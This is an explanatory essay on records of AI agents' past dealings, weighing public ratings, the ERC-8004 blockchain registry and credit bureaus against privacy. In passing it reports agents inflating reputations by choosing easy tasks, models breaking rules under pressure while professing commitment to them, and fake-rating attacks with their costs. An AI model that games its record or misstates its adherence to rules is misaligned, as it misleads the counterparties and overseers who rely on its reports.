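# Privacy and accountability in sharing records of what AI agents did

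## What an agent's record shows, and about whom

An AI agent is an AI system that acts for someone else, for example by buying goods, booking travel or negotiating a price. The person or organisation it acts for is its user, and the company or person that runs it is its operator. Its counterparty is whoever it deals with, which may be a human, a business or another agent. Counterparties often know nothing about the agent, so they look for a record, which is stored information about what the agent did in past dealings. The agent's reputation is what counterparties conclude from the record and act on when choosing whom to deal with.

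Online marketplaces have relied on records of past behavior since the 1990s, and lenders for much longer, and the privacy problem is as old as the practice. A record detailed enough for a stranger to decide whether to trust an agent can also reveal information about other people, such as the user whose errands the agent ran, the customers it served or the people who rated it. Proposals for agents range from fully public ratings to cryptographic proofs that reveal only one fact about an agent's history. How well any of them works depends on what the person or agent relying on the record needs to know and whom that information is about.

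### Why strangers want a history

Shoppers don't need to trust a grocer if they can inspect the fruit before paying, and over repeated visits they learn which grocers to trust. They also hear about other grocers from neighbours. *Trust Among Strangers in Internet Transactions* (Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2002) found that internet auctions had almost none of these supports. Among 1,000 eBay sellers, who sold 168,680 items over five months of 1999, 89.0% of buyer-seller pairs traded exactly once. Most repeat purchases fell within a few days of each other, often because buyers were saving on postage.

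A cheated buyer on eBay could not punish the seller by shopping elsewhere next time, because the buyer was not going to deal with that seller again anyway. But the buyer could leave a comment for later customers to see. A reputation system just collects feedback about past behaviour, adds it up and passes it on to people who were not there. Agents probably need this more than eBay's buyers did, because a program that compares every provider afresh for each purchase has even less reason to go back to the same one.

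Not everyone in a deal needs the other side's history, because the risk falls on whoever has to go first. eBay kept records on buyers too, but Resnick and Zeckhauser point out that the buyers' records mattered much less, because a seller could hold the goods until the money arrived.

In an invented case, a travel agent program books trips for one person, who has a medical condition. It has completed 200 bookings. Three led to disputes, and one dispute was upheld against the program because it had cancelled a room after the deadline. The program now asks a hotel it has never dealt with to hold a room without payment, and the hotel must decide whether to accept.

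A hotel paid up front would hardly care whether the guest turns up. Otherwise, it must hold the room before being paid. Suppose it earns $60 if the guest turns up and loses $140 if the room stands empty after it has turned someone else away. If *p* is the chance that the guest turns up, accepting the booking pays on average when 60*p* is greater than 140(1 − *p*), which means when *p* is above 70%. A program with no known record may or may not meet that threshold, but one with a single upheld dispute in 200 bookings easily does, provided that the earlier bookings were like this one.

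That proviso matters. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a paper on how agents hand tasks to one another, warns that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. If 190 of the 200 bookings were prepaid, the hotel has only ten relevant cases, and the upheld dispute may be one of them, but the headline figure would not reflect this.

Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, distinguish two quantities that a single score combines. The level of a reputation is how favourable the evaluations are, and its maturity is how much evidence supports them. In their economic model, both bring in business. A program with three perfect bookings has a better level than the travel program but is still the worse choice. Cairn, a working platform on which agents rate data sources, tools and other agents, accounts for this distinction when it calculates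 scores. According to Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, an entity with no ratings has a score of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a confidence of zero. One worst-possible rating lowers the score only to 0.458, and moving it far in either direction takes sustained evidence.

### Choosing a partner, finding who must answer

So far the hotel has only had to make a forecast. If it accepts the booking and the guest floods the bathroom, it also has to work out who pays. Accountability is the possibility of tracing harm to someone who must answer for it, and it requires different information from reputation. The hotel can make its forecast from counts without knowing a name, but to settle the repair bill it needs a name, or somebody who can supply one, and evidence about that stay rather than the other 200 bookings.

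People confuse the two partly because both are called "identifying the agent". *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026), written after a meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, gives four reasons for wanting to identify an agent. Someone may need to work out liability after a mistake. A service may want to offer agents a faster way to do business, and it also has to keep out malicious requests. Some businesses have money at stake, since an agent that finds the cheapest option never looks at an advertisement or an upgrade. Each purpose requires different facts, and some don't require identifying the agent at all. For example, a hotel can check that a program has authority to book a room without learning who gave it that authority.

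The name can be recorded without being shown. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes identity binding, which authenticates a person or company and then links that identity to an agent or its actions. The link can stay hidden from everyone except authorised parties, for instance until there is a lawsuit, or it can reveal only that some real person is responsible. The paper compares this to cars, which display a plate while a registry holds the owner's name. Similarly, the hotel could see the counts and know that a name is on record without seeing it.

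Computer scientists disagree about whether accountability requires identifying anyone, mostly because they define the word differently. Butler Lampson called it the ability to hold an entity responsible for its actions, which seems to require knowing who the entity is. *Towards a Formal Model of Accountability* (Feigenbaum, Jaggard and Wright, 2011) defines an entity as accountable for obeying a policy if, whenever it breaks the policy, there is some chance that it is punished or could be. Under this definition, nobody has to identify the violator or even notice the violation. The paper's example is the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. The punishment comes from the auction's rules, under which a bidder who misstates what the item is worth can only lose by it, either by overpaying or by missing a purchase worth making.

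On that reading, a damaged reputation already counts as accountability, which seems right for deterrence, but it does not pay for repairs to the bathroom. A deposit would, up to its amount, and beyond that the hotel needs a person or a company to claim against. In a companion paper, *Accountability and Deterrence in Online Life*, Feigenbaum, Hendler and colleagues themselves ask whether "deterrence" is the better general term. The narrower sense of accountability, in which the record leads to someone who can be held responsible, is the one that matters to a victim.

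The two purposes need different facts, but each is harder to achieve without the other. Gatta and colleagues argue that when no person or firm is answerable for an agent, the loss of reputation may be the main penalty for cheating. That penalty is smaller if the operator can drop the identity with the bad reputation and return under a new one, which is called whitewashing.

### What a record attaches to

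The statement "the agent has 200 bookings" is ambiguous. An agent consists of a model (the trained system that produces its decisions) plus instructions, memory and tools. An operator runs it and a user directs it. The booking history could belong to any of these.

Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, propose identifiers that would work somewhat like an aircraft's tail number, which can be used to look up that plane's incident and maintenance history. They say an incident report might apply to one running copy, to one user, to a system's dealings with one kind of party such as hospitals, to one dated version of a system, or to all its versions. This choice determines which conduct is averaged together.

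A record attached to the model would combine the conduct of many different agents. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 prominent agents, found that nearly all of them rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. A record kept at that level would cover both the careful travel program and a spam operation. The survey also found that most of the agents do not disclose by default that they are AI, so a counterparty may not know that there is an agent's record to look for.

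Ignoring the model is a mistake too. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, tested what happens when an operator keeps an agent's persona, memory and rules but changes the underlying model. Across 5,760 runs, they gave three models workplace decisions from 12 regulated fields and then pressed them to break the rules. Compliance differed by 3.3 percentage points between one pair of models, 2.5 between another, and 0.7 between the third, a gap that could be due to chance. In the pair with the largest gap, one model broke the rules in 2.9% of runs and the other in 6.2%, so switching from the first to the second would roughly double the violations. Asking the agent would not have revealed this, because every model's answers expressed strong commitment to the rules in every run. This is one multiple-choice benchmark, and the 2.5-point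 gap was barely statistically significant. Still, it shows that an agent's record on one model does not necessarily predict its behaviour on the next. If the rate of upheld disputes doubled from one in 200 bookings to one in 100, counterparties could take a very long time to notice.

The most precise thing to attach a record to is a running copy of an agent, or instance, which Chan and colleagues treat as roughly one chat session with one user. But most sessions end long before they build up a useful history. Chan and colleagues also suggest that a saved session should keep its identifier when someone reloads it, and that a conversation that splits into two branches should get two identifiers, each linked to the common ancestor. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) raises the question of whether both copies are the original when someone copies the same memory into two processes.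 If so, an operator can quickly turn one good record into a thousand. If not, someone has to decide which copy keeps the original's record.

An operator outlasts any copy of its agent and can be taken to court. Its record is useful for judging whether the company fixes its faults and pays its claims, but not very useful for predicting whether one particular guest will turn up, because the operator may serve a million others.

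The user decides which trips to take and when to cancel them, so the hotel could probably learn the most from a record attached to the user. But that record is also a file on a person. Chan and colleagues warn that identifiers carrying information about users could lead to harmful ranking of those users, with some unfairly losing access to services. When an agent serves only one person, its record is also a record of that person, even if it is labeled as the agent's. A list of the travel program's 200 bookings, for example, would show that person's travels.

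### Whom the record exposes

Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) write in *Visibility into AI Agents* that if agents stand in for people across many activities, information about the agents might amount to information about their users. They add that an agent may be easier to watch than a person because so much of its activity passes through the company that runs it.

Flanagan goes further and argues that a request to an agent can show not just what someone did, as a web browsing log does, but also what they were trying to achieve, under what constraints, and which decisions they were willing to hand over. For example, a browsing log might show that somebody visited several airline websites. The instruction behind those visits might be to find a flight that accommodates a certain medical condition, costs less than a certain amount, and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding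 out. No single company in that transaction needs all of this information, but Flanagan worries that what the parties exchange in order to trust an agent may let somebody piece it together afterwards.

Linkability, the ability to tell that two actions came from the same agent or user, makes the piecing together possible. A pseudonym, a lasting identifier other than a legal name, does not prevent linking and can even help, because it ties the actions together and omits only the name. A reputation needs some such link, because without one the 200 bookings would be unrelated events.

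With the travel program, the hotel sees one upheld dispute over a late cancellation and would like to know the reason. If the reason was a hospital admission, knowing that would reassure the hotel more than anything else in the file, but it is also the fact the user most wants to keep private.

An agent that sells a service also has a record, and that record can reveal things about other people. Minkus and Ross's *I Know What You're Buying* demonstrated this on eBay as it worked in 2014. A buyer's public page listed which sellers had left feedback and when, but hid the items. A seller's page listed the items and the times, but hid each buyer behind a shortened pseudonym. Matching the times on the two pages identified a single item for 49% of 5,580 purchases, and adding the letters in the pseudonym raised that to 96%. Minkus and Ross also compiled lists of accounts that had bought gun accessories,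 pregnancy tests and H.I.V. tests. A buyer who did nothing after the purchase could still end up on such a list, because the seller's customary friendly comment was enough.

Ratings by agents could reveal information about people as well as tools. On Cairn, a rating can include a description of the task and a written rationale, and anyone can read the ratings without logging in. The platform also offers an add-on for the coding agent Claude Code that drafts ratings automatically after each web search or tool call. Chard and colleagues have good reasons for wanting this detail, since the next agent cannot learn what went wrong from a number alone. But a rationale such as "failed while looking up drug interactions for a patient on dialysis", to invent an example, also discloses a patient's medical treatment.

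Exposing the user of a personal agent is easier to defend than exposing a customer in a seller's record. The user gives up some privacy but benefits from a good record, which gives them more opportunities. The customer gives up privacy so that the seller can look reliable to other people.

### Four design questions

Anyone who sets up a system of records has to settle four things.

An agent's operator knows the most about what the agent did but has a strong incentive to leave failures out of the record. Counterparties know only about their own dealings with the agent, and they can lie. In simulations of Cairn, pooled ratings withstood slander as long as most raters were honest, but failed abruptly once honest raters lost their majority.

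eBay and Cairn each keep all their records in one database. This makes the records easy to consult, but a thief could steal the whole database or a government could demand it. Alternatively, the agent or its user could hold the record and show it when asked, but they may have little reason to show the bad parts.

Chan and colleagues separate how detailed the information in a record is from how much of it a reader gets. A reader might receive summary statistics, entries without names, or entries with names, and might get every entry or only those for which there is a compelling reason. They would give each reader the least information that serves a legitimate purpose, which might be three numbers for the hotel and one full entry, with the name, for a court after the flood.

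Cairn's ratings lose half their weight every three days, which suits a web service that was broken on Monday and works again by Thursday. Under the same rule, the upheld dispute against the travel program and every booking that went well would each keep about a thousandth of their weight after a month.

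## The case for public records: seller ratings and open registries

The simplest arrangement is to publish every rating where anyone can read it. Supporters of public records point out that a hotel could then check a claim of 200 good bookings without taking the agent's word or paying a company that keeps files. Nobody can remove an agent from a list that has no owner, and an agent that leaves one marketplace can take its history to the next. A hotel that dislikes the published score can calculate its own from the individual ratings, perhaps counting only the bookings where payment came later.

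eBay provides some of this. Anyone can read a seller's ratings there, but eBay can close the seller's account, and a seller who moves to another site starts again with nothing. Still, eBay and Airbnb have run public ratings long enough to give some idea of whether buyers act on them and whether the people who write them are honest.

### What a good name is worth

A good reputation on eBay is worth money, though perhaps less than sellers think. In *The value of reputation on eBay*, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006) ran the first randomised field experiment on an internet reputation system. Co-author John Swanson sold vintage postcards on eBay and had a score above 2,000 with a single negative rating. He opened seven new accounts with no ratings and put together 200 pairs of similar lots. He sold one lot from each pair under his usual name and the other under a new one, assigned at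 random. Buyers got the same information, packaging and service either way.

Swanson's established account sold 63% of its lots and the new accounts sold 56%. After accounting for unsold lots, the researchers estimated that buyers would pay 8.1% more to the established account, or about $1.20 on a typical $15 lot. The estimate was barely statistically significant, with a plausible range from roughly zero to almost 19%. Past customers may also explain part of the difference, since people who had rated Swanson before the experiment made up 24% of the bidders on his own lots, counted lot by lot, and 11% on the new accounts' lots.

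The researchers then tried to damage the reputations of three of the new accounts. eBay accepts a rating only after a completed auction, so they used made-up buyers to purchase lots from those accounts and complain that the goods were not as described. Across 35 more pairs of lots, the accounts with complaints sold 14 lots and the accounts without complaints sold 16. Prices did not differ measurably either.

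Resnick and colleagues plausibly explain the result of this small test by suggesting that most buyers never clicked through to the comments. eBay's listing page showed only the number of positive ratings minus the number of negative ones, and a single complaint barely changes that. If most buyers looked no further, they missed useful information. In eBay data from 1999, sellers with five to twenty positive ratings and a clean record had trouble with 0.7% of their next sales, compared with 2.5% for similar sellers with one earlier blemish, although the second figure comes from only seven bad sales.

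Over a longer period, a first negative rating seems to hurt sales a great deal. Cabral and Hortacsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, followed individual eBay sellers and found that weekly sales growth fell from 5% to -8% after the first negative rating. Later negatives arrived 25% faster and did much less damage. The first rating may not have caused the whole drop, since the seller's service may already have been getting worse. But an earlier version of the study found that the percentage of negative ratings affected prices only after eBay began displaying percentages in 2003, which fits the idea that buyers react to the information they are shown.

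Cabral and Hortacsu also found that sellers with worse reputations were more likely to quit, and that sellers received more complaints than usual just before quitting. Some of them may have been taking advantage of a good reputation before they left, since a public record deters cheating only while its owner still wants to use it.

### Why unhappy buyers keep quiet

About half of eBay's buyers left ratings in 1999, and only 1% of the ratings sellers received were negative. Either almost all buyers were happy or the unhappy ones weren't leaving ratings. Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets*, argued from eBay's own data that disappointed buyers often leave no rating. They proposed dividing a seller's positive ratings by all sales instead of by all ratings. A seller with 100 sales, 60 positive ratings and no negative ones scores 100% by the usual method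 and 60% by theirs. A similar seller with 80 positive ratings would also score 100% by the usual method, but 80% by theirs.

Some buyers kept quiet out of politeness or because complaining takes time, and others feared retaliation. Buyers and sellers on eBay used to rate each other publicly, and a seller could wait for the buyer's rating before responding in kind, so a buyer who complained could expect a complaint in return. In *Engineering Trust*, Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2013) studied in the laboratory the patterns they saw on eBay and other sites. They found that returning praise and criticism in kind distorts ratings, and that changing when and how people see feedback can produce more accurate ratings, more trust and more efficient trade.

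eBay changed its rules twice. In 2007 it added separate scores for matters such as delivery time, which only buyers gave and which sellers saw only as averages. A seller could no longer tell which buyer had marked them down. In 2008 eBay stopped sellers from leaving negative ratings for buyers at all, and the overall quality of trade on the site improved as a result. The second change cost little, since sellers had hardly needed the buyers' records anyway.

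That solution works less well for renting rooms. The host and guest each take a risk on the other, so both need a record of the other. Before 2014, Airbnb published each review as soon as somebody submitted it, so whoever wrote second could respond in kind. According to Boston University's *How harnessing curiosity can improve online reviews*, Airbnb then tested hiding both reviews until both sides had written or one or two weeks had passed since checkout.

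Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz (2021), in *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-Sided Reputation Systems*, compared the two versions in a large experiment. Hiding a review from the person it concerned, even for two weeks, made the public record more honest. Retaliation and mutual flattery became less common, and average ratings fell. People also left more reviews, probably in part because they were curious to read what the other side had written.

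More honest ratings are worth having, but they don't automatically produce better decisions. Fradkin and Holtz (2022), in *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?*, describe another Airbnb experiment, which offered guests a coupon for reviewing places that had no reviews yet. The extra reviews were more negative on average, but the number of nights sold did not change and the quality of transactions did not improve. In a post about the paper, Fradkin explains that the reviews written for a coupon tracked quality less closely than the voluntary ones. He also says that the earlier experiment with hidden reviews had no detectable effect on market outcomes, even with large samples.

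These results complicate the case for making everything public. A public record is easier to check when it shows who wrote each rating and when, but the person being rated can see those details too.

### A registry that nobody owns

The most ambitious attempt at a public record for agents is ERC-8004, a standard for registering and rating them on Ethereum. Ethereum is a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep identical copies of and no single company can rewrite. In *ERC-8004*, De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) proposed giving every agent a "portable, censorship-resistant identifier". They expected businesses such as scoring services, auditors and insurers to build on the same public history. They also wanted checks to get stronger as the stakes rise, so that customer feedback might be enough for ordering a pizza but not for a medical diagnosis.

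ERC-8004 went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026 and on two related blockchains, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base, a few days later. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the version now in use, which has three parts.

The identity registry gives each agent a number and a token that the owner can transfer. The token links to a file, stored elsewhere, that describes the agent and lists its services.

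The reputation registry holds the ratings. Anyone can read each rating's score, the reviewer's blockchain address (a kind of account number), and up to two labels for what the score measures. A rating can also link to a separate file with details of the task or the payment. The registry has no official overall score. It has a function that averages ratings, but the reader must choose which reviewers to include.

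The third part, the validation registry, is for independent checks, such as rerunning the agent's work and posting the result. Xiong and colleagues found no working copy of it on any of the three chains by 13 May 2026, when their data ends, so for now the system relies on ratings alone.

A reviewer can revoke a rating, but the registry deliberately flags it instead of deleting it. If ratings could be deleted, an agent could pay or bully its critics into withdrawing them, and later customers would never know. A customer who sees 160 glowing ratings and 40 flagged as revoked has reason to ask the agent why. But a rating posted by mistake also stays up, and so does one that reveals something about a customer, which is hard to reconcile with laws on erasure.

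In the August 2025 draft proposal, an agent that accepted a task had to authorise the client to rate it. That would have kept out strangers with a grudge, but a dishonest agent could have authorised its friends and left out anyone likely to complain. In the live version, any address can rate an agent except those of its registered owner and operators.

Ratings also appear immediately, next to the rater's address. Airbnb worked roughly this way before 2014. If a client is itself a registered agent, the agent it rates can attack its reputation in return.

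### What the ratings contain

Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating on the three chains up to 13 May 2026, covering more than 173,000 agents and 155,000 ratings. They asked who registers agents, whether the registered identities mean anything and whether a reader can trust the ratings. To answer the last question, they looked for Sybil attacks, in which one party uses many identities, for example to rate its own agent.

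| Xiong and colleagues, to 13 May 2026 | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left once flagged ones are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of posting one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

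Most registered agents have little more than a name. The second row counts services that agents declared, whether or not those services responded. On Ethereum, 53% of the agents don't link to a file. Nearly 50,000 agents, almost all of them on BSC, have the same description: "AI-driven multi-chain trading agent with on-chain reputation".

To find Sybils, the researchers traced who first sent money to each reviewer's address and flagged reviewers with a common source. This method can flag strangers whose first money came from the same exchange, so the percentages are better read as the share of reviewers under suspicion. It can also miss fake reviewers, because it leaves out money that arrived through a smart contract (a program that runs on the blockchain).

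Some groups' behaviour is hard to explain innocently, though. On Base, one operator used a contract to fund 80 addresses. Each address gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 then did nothing further. At the median price, those 800 ratings would have cost about two dollars. On BSC, 20 reviewers with a common funder wrote 21,863 ratings, nearly three quarters of the chain's total.

Fake ratings sometimes raised scores and sometimes lowered them. Among agents that had both flagged and unflagged ratings, removing the flagged ones lowered the median score by 11 points on Ethereum and raised it by about 9 on BSC.

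An attacker can set an agent's score to almost any value with one rating, at least when the reader simply averages everyone's ratings. If an agent has *n* ratings that average *m*, a new rating of (*n* + 1)*t* − *nm* changes the average to *t*, and the registry allows ratings of almost any size. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero.

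Limiting ratings to a range of 0 to 100 would stop this trick, but an attacker could still raise an agent's average with fake perfect ratings. Raising the average of *n* existing ratings from *m* to *t* would take *n*(*t* − *m*)/(100 − *t*) perfect ratings, rounded up. An agent with 20 ratings averaging 60 could reach 90 with 60 fake ones, which would cost about 16 cents on Base. Real agents have so few ratings that the median one needs only a single perfect rating to reach 90.

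Even honest ratings are hard to use because reviewers don't agree on what the numbers mean. Some score from 0 to 5 and others from 0 to 100, sometimes under the same label. On Base, more than 700 "ratings" record an agent's revenue.

An agent's history also transfers poorly between chains. Only 629 agents list registrations on more than one chain, and nobody checks those claims. Among the 159 agents rated on both BSC and Base, scores on one chain were essentially unrelated to scores on the other. A reader would therefore have little reason to believe a history that an agent carried over from another chain.

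Supporters of ERC-8004 can reasonably reply that the standard does not guarantee a meaningful average of all ratings. Its specification includes a warning that fake reviewers can skew an unfiltered average, and it leaves scoring to other services. The study also supports the case for openness, since outsiders could download every rating, trace the money and publish their findings without permission. The Airbnb experiments, by contrast, needed Airbnb to run them.

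The registry was also less than four months old, and few real customers were using it. Among agents on Base whose income the researchers could trace, the median agent had received 70 cents. In a market with hardly any honest customers, most ratings will be fake under almost any rules. But this explanation doesn't help someone who has to choose an agent today, and the scoring services meant to filter out the fakes rely on the same ratings.

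### Making reviewers pay first

Xiong and colleagues recommend that every rating refer to a real transaction, such as a completed payment to the agent. Currently, depending on the chain, 98.7% to 100% of ratings include neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever made the kind of digital-dollar transfer that agents' customers typically use, and some of those may have paid someone other than the agent they reviewed.

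The standard has an optional field for proof of payment, but nobody checks what reviewers put there. On Base, 92.6% of the ratings with a supposed proof came from flagged reviewers, the same share as among ratings without any evidence. The proof would be useful only if the registry confirmed that the reviewer had paid the agent's registered account before posting the rating.

It can be hard to tell from a payment alone which agent eventually received the money, because several agents may share one account and some payments go through an escrow service, which holds the money until the work is done. Of 669 ratings on Base that cited a particular kind of payment reference, 668 led to the same escrow account. Linking ratings to payments would also make customers easier to trace, since a payment trail shows who bought from whom.

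Even a perfect check would stop slander better than self-praise. Someone who wants to slander a competitor would first have to buy something from it, but an operator who wants to praise its own agent would be paying itself, so it would lose only the fees. eBay's rule had the same weakness. When Resnick and colleagues needed fake complaints, they bought postcards from accounts that their own co-author ran.

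The study therefore suggests other changes alongside proof of payment. Influencing a score should cost more when more money is at stake, for instance through a deposit that a dishonest reviewer would lose. The registry should limit the combined weight of reviewers with the same funder. It should also limit the weight of any single reviewer, since one reviewer on Base rated the same agent 1,181 times. Each label should have a fixed scale. If the score were the median rating instead of the average, an attacker would need to control about half of the ratings to move it at will.

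Some developers have started fixing this without waiting for the standard to change. Nuwa, a modified copy of the registry, restricts scores to between 0 and 100, and the Helixa service ignores the average and computes its own score for agents on Base. These fixes help only the people who use them. Xiong and colleagues reported their findings to the Ethereum team behind the standard before publishing.

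On the public forum for discussing *ERC-8004*, one developer proposes calculating reputation from completed payments and lost deposits instead of opinions. Another points out that reputation isn't portable when a company's agent pays through a custodian, a regulated firm that controls the account. The payment history and feedback build up under the custodian's key, so the agent loses them if the company changes custodians, even though the system was supposed to free agents from depending on any one company.

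### What the hotel would see

Suppose the travel program has registered on Base, and the hotel looks it up before holding the room. The hotel finds a file describing a booking service and 200 ratings that average 97. The most common label is "trust". The hotel needs a better than 70% chance that the guest will turn up, but it can't compare the 97 with that threshold because the 97 isn't a probability of turning up. It might measure how quickly the program answers messages.

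The hotel could discard all the reviewers who share a first funder, but for most rated agents on Base, this would leave no ratings to judge the agent by. It would do better to count only ratings from other hotels it already knows, which the registry's averaging function allows. If twelve of them had rated the agent and eleven said that the guest arrived, that would be real but limited evidence. But most small hotels don't know the blockchain addresses of twelve other hotels. They would need somebody to compile and maintain a list of genuine reviewers, and whoever did that would have a lot of power over which agents get rooms.

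The page would also show the upheld dispute. Perhaps the hotel that lost money gave the program a zero for cancelling late, then revoked the rating after learning that the guest had been in hospital. The zero would still be there, with its date and a flag marking it as revoked. The addresses of all the other hotels would be there too, and anyone who matched each address to its hotel could follow the guest from city to city.

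## The case for a regulated record-keeper: credit bureaus

Few small hotels could put together their own list of honest reviewers, but they could pay a company to do it. Lenders solved a similar problem by paying credit bureaus, which collect lenders' reports on how their customers repay, keep them out of public view and sell them to other lenders. With a credit bureau, unlike a registry that nobody owns, the law limits who can read a file and gives its subject a way to correct it, and there is a named company to sue if things go wrong.

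### How a bureau works

*Information Sharing, Lending and Defaults* (Jappelli and Pagano, 1999) describes how a credit bureau works. Lenders send the bureau data on their customers. The bureau adds information from courts and public registers and compiles a file on each borrower. When somebody applies for a loan, the lender buys a report, which cost about a dollar in the United States and Britain at the time.

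Every lender would like to read other lenders' data without sharing its own, so credit bureaus require members to contribute data in return for access. They can fine a member that withholds data or reports it inaccurately, or cut off its access. American Express once bought so many reports that it got away with contributing nothing. Bureau membership helps with two of the problems with public ratings. Members have to keep reporting, whereas only about half of eBay's buyers left ratings. And because a bureau signs a contract with each member, an operator would have trouble faking good reports from 80 invented hotels.

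The files can be very revealing. Jappelli and Pagano reproduce a sample of the most basic type of file from Australia's largest bureau. It gives the borrower's date of birth, licence number, employer and two addresses, along with three defaults, a court judgment and his directorship of a failed company. It lists eight earlier credit enquiries, with the date and lender for each. It also gives his wife's name and date of birth and shows which debts were partly hers.

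In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 limits who can see such a file. Its section *Permissible purposes of consumer reports*, published on govinfo, allows a bureau to supply a report only for listed purposes. These include lending, insurance, hiring, a court order, the subject's written instructions and a legitimate business need in a transaction the subject initiated. The recipient must certify its purpose, so a neighbour can't look somebody up out of curiosity.

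The subject can see the file and challenge it. Govinfo's *Procedure in case of disputed accuracy* requires the bureau to investigate a dispute free of charge, normally within 30 days, and to pass it on to whoever supplied the information. The bureau must correct or delete any entry that proves wrong or can't be verified. If the dispute remains unresolved, the subject can add a short statement, which the bureau may limit to 100 words, and later reports must include it or a summary.

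Few people would think to check a file they have never heard of, so the Act also puts a duty on whoever reads the file. A company that turns somebody down because of a report must tell them so and name the bureau. The rules, printed with govinfo's *Public record information for employment purposes*, also require it to explain that the bureau did not make the decision and that the person can get a free copy and dispute any errors.

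### When the score is the decision

European law is stricter on that last point. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent.

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) applied this rule to credit scores in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, had given a lender negative information about a woman, and the lender refused her a loan. SCHUFA told her her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

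If the court had accepted this, the woman would have had nobody to ask for an explanation. The lender couldn't explain the score, and SCHUFA, which could, hadn't made the decision. The CJEU held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA would therefore need to fit one of the exceptions and provide its safeguards.

The ruling depends on a factual finding that banks almost always refused the loan when the score was too low (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The rule might not apply to a bureau whose customers treat its score as one factor among several.

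A later case dealt with how much a scoring company must explain. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) reports that her credit score was good. The CJEU's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says the scoring company must explain which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough. It might be better to tell her how different data would have changed the result. If the company claims the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the secret to a regulator or court, which decides how much she can see.

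These cases support the argument for regulated record-keepers, since both customers had a company to pursue and a court willing to hear them. But the remedy was too slow for someone who has been refused a hotel room for Friday. The woman in the SCHUFA case complained to the regulator in October 2018, and the CJEU ruled in December 2023. The case then still had to go back to a German court.

### Whether sharing records helps

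Jappelli and Pagano surveyed credit bureaus and central banks around the world and found that bank lending was higher and credit risk was lower in countries where lenders shared information. Whether they shared it through a private bureau or a public register made no detectable difference.

A credit bureau gives lenders better information, which can help them pick safer borrowers. A bank also loses some of its power to overcharge a good customer when its competitors can see that the customer is good. And borrowers have more reason to repay if the next lender will see a default. But total lending could fall if lenders reduce lending to risky borrowers by more than they increase it to safe ones. The average default rate could even rise while each borrower becomes more reliable, because a bureau may bring in riskier people who previously couldn't borrow.

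Comparing countries at one time can't show that the bureaus caused the difference, since countries with good bureaus may also have better courts or richer borrowers. *Private credit in 129 countries* (Djankov, McLiesh and Shleifer, 2007) also used data from 1978 to 2003 to follow countries over time, and found that private credit rose relative to the size of the economy after a country introduced a registry. Registries mattered most in poorer countries, while the legal powers of creditors mattered more in richer ones. One explanation is that lenders rely more on a borrower's history when they can't count on a court to recover the money.

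That is encouraging for agents, because suing a stranger over one hotel night their software mishandled is rarely worthwhile, even in a country with excellent courts. Going from loans to bookings is still a big step, because a loan default is a fairly clear event that lenders everywhere record in similar ways, while hotels, shops and software companies would first have to agree on what counts as a failure by an agent.

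### Errors, leaks and new uses

A 2003 law ordered the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, to study how accurate credit files were. The Commission published its main results in a report dated December 2012. In the study, 1,001 people reviewed their files from the three national bureaus with expert help. About 26% found at least one potentially important error in at least one file. After they filed disputes, 21% of all participants had a file changed and 13% saw their credit score change. About 5% had errors serious enough that they might have been paying more for loans.

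Disputes often work. About four in five of the participants who filed one got some kind of change, but they had help that most people don't get. Errors also go uncorrected when people never read their files.

Some errors occur when a bureau puts one person's debts in another person's file. The same 2003 law required the Commission to consider whether bureaus should have to match more identifying details, and the effects of accepting partial matches of Social Security numbers. Matching could be more accurate for agents, since a program can sign its requests with a cryptographic key that no other program has, but the key would not show which copy of the program a record belongs to.

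Agents could also overwhelm the dispute process. The process works partly because most people rarely complain, but software could contest every unfavorable entry within seconds. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026) reports that objections to property-tax valuations in one Dutch municipality rose by 400% after a company launched an AI service for filing them. The US Act lets bureaus reject frivolous disputes, but someone still has to identify them. Because bureaus must delete disputed entries they can't verify within 30 days, a surge in objections could remove many accurate records.

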